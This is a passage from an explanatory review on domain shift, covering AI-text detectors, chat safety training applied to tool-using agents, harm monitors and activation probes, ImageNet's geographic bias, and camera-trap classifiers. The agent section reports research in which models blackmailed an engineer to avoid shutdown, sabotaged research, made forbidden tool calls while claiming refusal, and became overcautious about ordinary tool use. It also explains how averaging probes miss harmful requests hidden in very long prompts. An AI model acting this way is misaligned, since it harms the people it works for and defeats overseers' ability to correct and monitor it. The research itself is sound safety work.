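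Detectors may be especially likely to mistake some kinds of academic text for machine writing, whoever the author is. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a 2023 study in which detectors were especially prone to flag literature reviews, perhaps because such reviews are formulaic. The evidence that detectors also mistake autistic writers' style for a machine's was still anecdotal when *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* addressed the question.

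A plagiarism checker can point to the source of a copied passage, but a detector gives only a verdict and a score, so someone falsely accused has little to check the accusation against. Pudasaini and colleagues argue that institutions should ask for test results from settings like their own before using a detector, and should forbid penalties based on its score alone.

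## Safety data from chat conversations used for AI agents

A corpus can also stop fitting when people start using the model trained on it for a new kind of work. AI companies used example conversations to train chat assistants to behave safely. They then turned the assistants into agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account.

Safety training usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses, such as a refusal to help with fraud. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods train the model only on situations the developers thought to include.

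### What changes when a model acts

In a chat, a person and an assistant take turns writing fairly short messages. An agent's transcript can be far longer, and much of it may be text that neither the user nor the agent wrote, such as web pages, files and program output. The agent also writes tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, often with nobody watching.

A harmful answer in a chat does damage only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent can do the damage itself. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), from Microsoft, notes that a single wrong step, such as entering a password, can be irreversible. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between unsafe advice, tool calls that a safeguard blocks, and tool calls that take effect. A test that covers only the model's answers misses both kinds of tool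 call.

OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer, though the post gives no figures. OpenAI also found that tests designed for shorter tasks had missed some failures, and that a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even when each step looks fine.

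### The same request in chat and with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a refusal in chat carries over to tool use. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for chat and another for a model with tools. They used fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected data or left out a required authorisation.

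| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all harmful requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused. Chat refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to which model is safer as an agent. False alarms can't explain much of this difference, since the rules for detecting unsafe calls flagged at most 3.4% of any model's runs on harmless requests.

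Command R's low figure is limited evidence of safety. The model called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions did not. When the standing instructions included safety reminders, the share of chat refusals followed by an unsafe call fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

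All five are fairly small or old open models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. Even with safety reminders, this happened 219 times, and a test that looks only for refusals would have marked those cases as safe.

### What Anthropic changed in Claude's training

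Neither comparison varied the training data, so neither can show that chat-based safety training caused the gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from Anthropic, which develops Claude. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the reinforcement learning for harmlessness used chats without tool calls. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But when Claude 4 was tested as an agent in fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

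The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might have left gaps, where Claude would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. They favour the third. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied less to other characters.

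They also found that behaviour improved during further reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence about the second, because the training used only environments aimed at harmlessness. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning other models on agent tasks without attention to safety made harmful actions more likely. Gaps in the safety data and side effects of training for agent work could both contribute.

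Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets to see which would make it safer. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of fictional scenario, designed to get it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
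| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats helped much more than the agent scenarios without ethical reasoning, even though those scenarios closely resembled the test. In the chats, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, without using tools. So chat data can improve an agent's behaviour, and Claude 4's problem was not simply that its safety data came from chats.

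The quality of the advice strongly affected the rate of misbehaviour. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional data.

Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can also make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

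Anthropic also added descriptions of tools that were never needed and more varied system prompts to the chats it used for reinforcement learning, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The post's introduction says that this "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but the results section describes a "small but significant" increase in how fast the model improved. Because Anthropic made both additions together, the experiment can't show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

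### Training on agent tasks and its cost

Other researchers have written safety data specifically for agents. *AgentAlign* (2025) reports safety improvements of 35.8% to 79.5% across three model families, with little loss of performance on harmless tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes training on comparisons between whole sequences of actions, which reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50%.

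However, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that AgentAlign's training made a small model, Qwen3-4B, much worse at using tools. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on a test of tool use over several turns, and from 86% to 65% on another test. It had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. These tests required exact sequences of correct calls, while AgentAlign's own evaluation used the harmless tasks from a safety benchmark. An agent that rarely acts will look safe, so safety evaluations also need to include a demanding test of ordinary work.

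### How far broad training carries over

Training on general principles is appealing because developers can't write an example for every situation an agent will meet. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They added a small amount of data to ordinary reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The data consisted of realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering.

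The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model trained for equally long without this data. The 44 included some evaluations of harmful behaviour by agents. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in other fields. These results are good evidence that safety training can carry over between domains, although the count of 44 doesn't show how large the gains were for agents.

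Results from training on documents about well-behaved AIs are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a similar approach on a model about the size of o4-mini, using 340 million tokens of documents. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On agent tests, its average score did not differ significantly from the score of a model trained without the documents, or even one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs.

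The two experiments differed in their documents, models and tests. OpenAI also deliberately left out later safety training, which could matter because *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents about a model's principles change what it learns from later fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Documents may therefore help mainly by making later safety examples more effective, but nobody has tested whether this explains OpenAI's result.

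An agent that passes the original blackmail tests may still misbehave in other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found four other kinds of failure in newer models from several companies, again in simulations. They were looking for failures, so their results show that these can happen but not how common they are in ordinary use.

### Classifiers trained on chats and used on agents

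Developers also use classifiers to monitor conversations and agents for harm. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) studies whether classifiers trained on one domain work in another. Martin and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3 models to answer a classification question about a text with a single token, 1 or 0. One training set contained short chats, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They tested the models on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had secretly done something harmful that nobody asked for.

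Training on the chats gave 75% of the improvement that training on agent transcripts gave. The chats still helped when the researchers also had some agent transcripts, even at 14 chats per transcript. Less related data, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, helped less on the agent transcripts.

The fine-tuned models sometimes did worse on familiar text when the question changed. One model correctly answered whether the user was French before it was trained on cyberattack chats, but afterward it tended to answer "yes" if the chat was about a cyberattack. In another test, a model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when asked only about cyberattacks.

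This could happen because every cyberattack chat in the training data came with the same question, so a model could get the labels right without using the question. Testing on held-out chats with that question would not reveal the shortcut. If the chat alone counts as the input, the new question causes concept shift, because the correct label for the same chat changes.

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both faults but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Each classification example contributed one token to the training, while an average response to a general instruction contributed about 4,000, so mixing the two left the classification examples with little influence. Training on classification first preserved most of its benefit. Martin and Roger tested only a few tasks and mostly one family of models, so the 75% may not hold for other tasks or models.

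### Short training texts and long prompts

Monitoring every conversation with a second language model takes a lot of computation. An activation probe needs less. It is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short texts. The short test prompts had under 10,000 tokens, while the long prompts, which contained a lot of computer code, could reach about a million.

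| Classifier | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Redesigned probe, trained without long prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

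The averaging probe gives every token a score and takes the mean,

f = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ,

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's internal activation at token j, and w is the set of weights the probe has learned. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any mean above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 1.75. In one of 900,000 tokens, it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request. The right label hasn't changed, but averaging has removed most of the evidence for it.

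An attention probe, which gives some tokens more weight than others, still missed too many harmful long prompts. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long texts might have caught more of the harmful ones. Training on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The redesigned probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text outside a window can't lower that window's score. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer text offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One probe that relied on individual top-scoring tokens missed no long harmful prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

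Probes can carry over well between other kinds of text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on machine-written conversations to detect when a lot was at stake. On other test sets, the probes did about as well as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

Probes that recognise high stakes may transfer unusually well to new kinds of conversation. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. On real conversations, the median AUROC was 0.87 for recognising high stakes, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions. A reply can fail to follow instructions in very different ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a document the user supplied, and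 training on examples of one failure did little to help the probe detect the others.

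## Web photographs used to recognise objects in homes around the world

Image classifiers also fail outside the domain of their training corpus, even on ordinary objects such as soap. Many were trained on ImageNet, a corpus of labelled web photographs first released in 2009. Most researchers use a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images that was prepared for an annual competition.

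### How ImageNet was gathered

The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team searched for each category's names on several image search engines. These included Google, Yahoo and the photo-sharing site Flickr, according to a poster from the project, ImageNet (2009). To find more pictures, the team added broader terms to the names, as in "whippet dog", and translated the searches into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

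Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then marked which pictures showed the object. The team kept a picture only if a convincing majority of workers agreed. A check of 1,500 competition images found only five labelling errors.

The photographs are much less varied than the world, however, because they show what people chose to photograph and share. *Corner Cases* (2025) points out that photographers tend to put the object in the centre, and it fills 36% of the picture in an average competition category. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) describes one category in which almost every picture is a centred close-up of a dog's face. Mugs and soap dispensers in the photographs mostly stand upright on tables, according to *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017).

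Most of the photographs also come from a few rich countries. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) identified the country for some of the 14 million images in the full ImageNet. About 45% of these came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. In Open Images, a later corpus, 60% of the images with an identifiable country came from six countries in North America and Europe. Images with a known location may differ from the rest, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance.

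### Copying the procedure

Models lose accuracy even on a test set built to closely match ImageNet's. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new Flickr images uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's and had Mechanical Turk workers check them in much the same way. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. One of the best models dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%.

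The newest models' scores fell slightly less than those of older models. This suggests that developers' years of tuning on the original test images had not inflated the scores, since the newest models should then have lost the most. The ranking of the models also barely changed, so the original test was still a good guide to which model was better, unlike the held-out novels in the invented crime example, which favoured the worse rule for news.

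How the researchers selected the images mattered a great deal. They recorded the share of workers who confirmed each image's label and used that share to build three test sets from the same pool of candidates. All three contain only correctly labelled images.

| Images selected | Average share of workers confirming the label | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
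| With a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| With the highest shares | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first set should have been about as hard as ImageNet, where the average share was 71%, but it was harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. With only about ten workers per image, the measured share depends partly on chance. The Flickr candidates were probably less clear than ImageNet's pictures on the whole, so those with high shares had often got them by chance. The researchers compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping the ones that always land heads, which look two-headed until they are tossed again.

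When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average share was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the copy. They estimate that this slight, unintended difference in how clear the pictures were to people lowered the models' scores by about eight points, which leaves only 3.6 of the 11.7 points they set out to explain.

### Soap in Nepal and in Britain

Photographs from other countries differ from ImageNet's in more obvious ways. Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of categories such as "bridegroom" from their own communities. Models trained on ImageNet and Open Images were much less likely to recognise these than the standard test pictures. The ImageNet model often labelled the bridegrooms as chain mail. Clothing may not fully explain the errors, because the face was among the parts of the picture that most influenced the model in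 every case the researchers examined. The test may understate the problem, because web search relies partly on image classifiers and may have missed the pictures that are hardest to recognise.

Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects, taken by photographers in 264 homes in 54 countries rather than found through web search. It includes each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used 20,455 of the photographs to test five commercial image-recognition services and a model trained on public data. Raters in the United States judged whether any of each system's top five answers matched the object.

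Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. The table shows the labels the commercial services gave to photographs of soap in two homes.

| Service | Soap in Nepal ($288 a month) | Soap in the UK ($1,890 a month) |
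|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | food, cheese, bread, cake, sandwich | toilet, design, art, sink |
| Clarifai | food, wood, cooking, delicious, healthy | people, faucet, healthcare, lavatory, wash closet |
| Google | food, dish, cuisine, comfort food, spam | product, liquid, water, fluid, bathroom accessory |
| Amazon | food, confectionery, sweets, burger | sink, indoors, bottle, sink faucet |
| IBM | food, food product, turmeric, seasoning | gas tank, storage tank, toiletry, dispenser, soap dispenser |

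All five services mistook the Nepalese soap for food. Only IBM's mentioned soap for the British photograph, but the others recognised the bathroom or something in it. A model that relies on an object's surroundings will do worse in homes where people keep soap and toothbrushes outside the bathroom.

DeVries and colleagues blame the geography of the training corpora and the use of English search terms to collect images. A Flickr search for "wedding" or "spices" returns visibly different pictures in English and in Hindi. ImageNet also used translated searches, but Hindi was not among the languages, so they can only have helped partly.

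Income also matters within a single country. In the 2,221 photographs from India, accuracy again tended to be higher for richer households.

### Ordinary objects in unusual positions

Objects from familiar kinds of homes can also be hard to recognise if the photograph is unusual. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), nearly 6,000 crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes. The researchers chose at random which of four rooms each worker should use, how to turn the object and which of three angles to photograph it from, so a chair might lie on its back in a bedroom. They kept 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

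Six models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's own pictures, in the categories the two datasets share. In a preliminary test, seven people identified about 95% of the objects in ObjectNet.

To find out what caused the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared the conditions in which one model, ResNet-152, did best and worst. Its accuracy differed by 15 percentage points between the best and worst rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the conditions separately for each category before averaging, so chance differences inflate these figures. An average category has about 160 photographs, or 40 per room, and the model recognised 29% of photographs on average in the shared categories. If it were equally likely to recognise an object in every room, its best and worst rooms would still differ by about 15 points by chance.

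The effect of the room is therefore uncertain. Barbu and colleagues also report that accuracy mostly recovers when they keep only the better conditions, but choosing conditions by their results has the same flaw. Deciding in advance which rooms are usual for an object would make the test fairer.

There is better evidence that rotation matters. *Are we done with object recognition?* used videos in which a person turned an object in front of a robot. Models made errors at regular intervals, when a mug or soap dispenser was no longer upright. They also failed when the object was far away and looked small. Size may explain part of the drop on ObjectNet too, since *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) found that zooming in on the centre of ObjectNet's pictures improved the accuracy of nearly every model tested.

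Barbu and colleagues used ObjectNet's own pictures to retrain the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's internal features into category labels. Training on eight pictures per category raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to only 50%.

### Objects, surroundings and labels

In Dollar Street photographs, the object and its surroundings usually change together. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. Annotators compared about 14,000 of the photographs with three typical pictures of the same category and marked which of 16 factors, such as colour, pose and background, differed.

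Pose, background and pattern were the most common differences at every income level. Most factors were about equally common in rich and poor homes, but annotators noted an unusual texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and only 2.0% from high-income ones. Unusual backgrounds may therefore cause errors at every income level without explaining much of the difference in errors between rich and poor homes. But the annotators didn't record how unusual each background was, so backgrounds in poorer homes could still be more unusual.

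The researchers also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Its accuracy, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five, fell by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Unusual texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects were most closely associated with the gap, so the objects and their surroundings both seem to contribute. Texture alone can't explain most of the fall, because even a model that failed on every photograph marked for texture would lose only about 10 points.

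Some of the errors come from Dollar Street's labels, which may describe what a household uses an object for. DeVries and colleagues note that the "refrigerators" in poorer homes include pots and pans used to keep things cool. A model that outputs "pot" for one of these is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object. This is concept shift, because the same pot would have a different label in ImageNet, unlike a chair lying on its back, which would still be labelled a chair.

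*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) adds two descriptions to each Dollar Street photograph. For example, a photograph of a straw mat labelled "bed" also gets the descriptions "object used for sleeping" and "straw mat". Researchers can then test separately whether a model recognises the object and whether it recognises its use.

Regional differences in how people understand the labels seem to matter less. Gustafson and colleagues took the 18% of photographs whose labels their annotators had disputed and showed them to people in six countries. Raters from the region where the photograph was taken rejected the label 49% of the time, compared with 47% for raters from elsewhere.

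### What larger image-text corpora changed

Models trained on much larger and more varied corpora have nearly closed the gap on ObjectNet. The table compares ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet, with a large version of CLIP. The figures come from Recht and colleagues, Barbu and colleagues, and *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023).

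| Accuracy, % | ImageNet | Re-collected ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 29 |
| CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

The two models do about equally well on ImageNet, but CLIP is more than 40 points ahead on ObjectNet. CLIP also differs from ResNet-152 in design and training method, so the table can't show that the corpus caused the gap. Richards and colleagues cite other research that found CLIP's training data was the main reason it performs better on new kinds of images.

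Image-recognition models have improved much less on photographs from around the world than on some other test collections. Richards and colleagues tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a collection of 61,000 photographs of objects from six world regions. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rose by 34 points on GeoDE and 19 on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 63 points on ObjectNet and two collections of drawings and other renditions.

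Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The older ResNet models had an average gap of 14.5 points between the two regions, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0. On GeoDE, the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Richards and colleagues report that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled, but they compare the best models with the weakest, which probably recognised too few objects in either region to show a large gap. The increase from ResNet to CLIP is much smaller, but it shows that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

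The researchers reduced the gap in accuracy between regions by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on part of Dollar Street. Using bigger models or more training data did not reduce it. The gaps in the table are the largest differences in accuracy between any two regions.

| | Dollar Street accuracy | Dollar Street gap | GeoDE accuracy | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 17.1 points | 65.4% | 4.9 points |
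| After retraining | 76.8% | 5.5 points | 77.0% | 1.6 points |

A new last layer more than tripled the model's accuracy on Dollar Street, so the model could evidently already extract much of the information it needed from the photographs. Part of the gain must come from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels. The results on GeoDE are better evidence of a general improvement, because the model had not trained on any GeoDE pictures.

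### Gaps in 2025 and 2026

Average error on GeoDE is now low. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports an error of 6.0% for a model trained on 1 billion examples, 4.9% with 10 billion and 4.8% with 100 billion. By then, further data of the same kind barely reduced the error. These averages could still hide a regional gap. With six regions of equal size, an average error of 4.8% could mean 29% in one region and none in the others.

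The income gap remained large in 2025. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter image model from Meta that scored 23% lower on low-income homes than on high-income ones. It scored about as well on middle-income homes as on high-income ones, so the gap is concentrated among the poorest homes. The relative difference between its scores for Europe and Africa was just over 14%, compared with more than 17% for the previous version, DINOv2. DINOv3 learned without captions, so its results may not apply to vision-language models such as CLIP or to chat assistants that accept photographs.

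*STAMP* (2026) tests a method for predicting how well image models will do in a new domain without using any data from it. On 1,600 Dollar Street photographs, models the method rated highly were more accurate for both richer and poorer homes, but their advantage in percentage points was larger for richer homes. ImageNet accuracy also predicted the models' ranking on Dollar Street well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). A developer choosing a model for poorer homes could therefore start with its ImageNet score, but would need photographs from such homes to find out how often it fails there.

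## Wildlife cameras: recognising the place instead of the animal

In the Dollar Street photographs, objects and their surroundings usually changed together, which made it hard to tell how much the background mattered. Camera traps allow a cleaner test. These are fixed cameras that take pictures, often in short bursts, when heat or movement triggers them. Ecologists use them to find out which animals live in an area, and a single survey can produce millions of pictures. No photographer chooses the shot. Apart from changes in light, weather and vegetation, every picture from one camera has the same background, so each camera is a small domain of its own.

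### How a clearing comes to mean deer

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pictures from a camera in a clearing, 900 of deer and 100 of foxes, and 1,000 from a camera by a stream, 100 of deer and 900 of foxes. Training adjusts a classifier to make fewer mistakes on these pictures, and it can be right 90% of the time by ignoring the animal and answering "deer" for the clearing and "fox" for the stream. The background fills most of each picture and hardly changes, while the animals are often small, blurred or half out of the frame. The classifier may also learn what a deer looks like, but when the animal is hard to make out, its answer can depend on the background.

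If the developers set aside a random tenth of the pictures for testing, the test set has the same two backgrounds and nearly the same mix of animals at each, so the background rule again scores about 90%. Photos taken in bursts make the test even easier, because one frame may go into the training set and the next, taken a second later, into the test set.

Splitting by camera puts all of a camera's pictures in either the training set or the test set, so the test set has none of the backgrounds that the background rule depends on. At a third camera, in a similar clearing where 900 of 1,000 pictures show foxes, the rule would score 10%.

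Moving to a new camera is concept shift for a classifier that relies on the clearing, as moving to news was for the crime classifier that received only two words as input. The background is a shortcut, like the hospital markings that the pneumonia detector used, but it is also real evidence as long as the camera stays in place. A project that never moves its cameras loses much less by using it.

### Familiar and new cameras

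Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, a region small enough for the plants and animals to be much the same at every camera. They trained on pictures that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, tested on nine other cameras, and used the last one to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they also tested on pictures that the ten training cameras took on odd-numbered days. The classifier, pretrained on ImageNet, chose among 15 animals or groups of animals, such as "coyote" or "bird".

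| Share of answers that were wrong | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out of the picture | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped, using the most confident answer in each burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

Errors more than doubled at new cameras in all three rows. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably doesn't explain the increase. The background may not explain all of it either, since the cameras also differed in type, angle and flash.

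The paper opens with photographs of cows as an illustration. Clarifai, one of the services that mislabelled Nepalese soap as food, labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. Its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea did not include "cow". One picture got "water", "beach" and "seashore", and the other got "mammal" but nothing more specific.

*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar drop, using 47,279 pictures from 36 places in Canada. The best model was right 95.6% of the time at places it had trained on and 68.7% at others. A far larger corpus did not remove the problem. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* describes a model trained on 3 million pictures from 18 American studies. It was 96.8%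 accurate on its own test and between 36% and 91% accurate on collections from elsewhere.

### Training methods meant to ignore the camera

If developers know which camera took each picture, they can try to train a classifier that works equally well for every camera. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic domain mismatches. Its iWildCam dataset has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries, and the classifier chooses among 182 labels, including "empty". The researchers trained on pictures from 243 cameras and tested on pictures from 48 new cameras, as well as pictures the training cameras took on other days.

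They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with three methods that use the camera's identity:

- CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the averages and correlations of the network's internal features.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final classifier would differ from camera to camera.
- Group DRO concentrates on whichever camera the model currently handles worst.

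| Macro-F1, % | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 |

Only CORAL beat ordinary training at new cameras, by 1.8 points, which is not much more than the variation between repeated runs. On eight of the ten WILDS datasets, ordinary training did better than every alternative the researchers tried. The clear exception was a dataset for recognising toxic online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to 70%. The method could give that group more weight because it was already in the training data, but it can't do this for a camera that is missing from the data.

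With ordinary training, accuracy on iWildCam fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, because about a third of the pictures are empty and a few common species make up many of the rest. Macro-F1 gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and the rare species are often the ones ecologists most need to find. Results also vary between groups of new cameras. On another 32, which the researchers used to choose training settings, accuracy was lower, at 62.7%, but macro-F1 was higher, at 37.4%. A test on a handful of new cameras therefore gives only a rough estimate of performance at the next one.

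### Cropping the animal out

The most common fix is to find the animal first and show the classifier only that part of the picture. In the experiment by Beery and colleagues, this cut the error at new cameras from 41.0% to 19.6%. But people had marked where the animals were, so getting the same result without them would require a program that can find the animals too.

Finding animals carries over to new cameras better than naming them. On single pictures, the researchers' detectors scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar cameras and 71 at new ones, and on whole bursts the scores were nearly the same. This makes it practical to share one detector and train local classifiers, as Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. Their detector, MegaDetector, marks where the animals are without naming the species, and many wildlife projects now use it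 as the first step.

Later tests confirm that cropping helps. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024) report in *To crop or not to crop* that cropping improved macro-F1 by around 25% on a very large collection. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), cropping raised accuracy by 10.3%, 5.2% and 10% on three datasets, but performance was still around 15% lower at new locations than at familiar ones.

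Removing the background may be only part of the reason cropping helps. In the 2018 experiment, cropping cut errors by 57% at familiar cameras and 52% at new ones. If it worked mainly by removing a misleading background, it should have helped proportionally more at the new cameras. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps at every camera. But enlargement may not be the whole explanation either, since *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) found that crops beat whole frames even when the frames had four times the usual width and height in pixels. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) also found that crops worked better and attributes this to the missing background.

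### More cameras or more pictures

Training on more pictures from the same cameras improves accuracy at new cameras only slightly. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the cropped pictures from their ten cameras, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% respectively.

The direct evidence for adding cameras instead is weaker than the argument for it. The argument is that a background that appears with many different animals is a poor guide to any of them, and that each background is less useful in a corpus that has many. But in the same experiment, performance at new cameras barely changed as the number of training cameras rose from two to ten. The researchers expected an improvement only with far more than ten.

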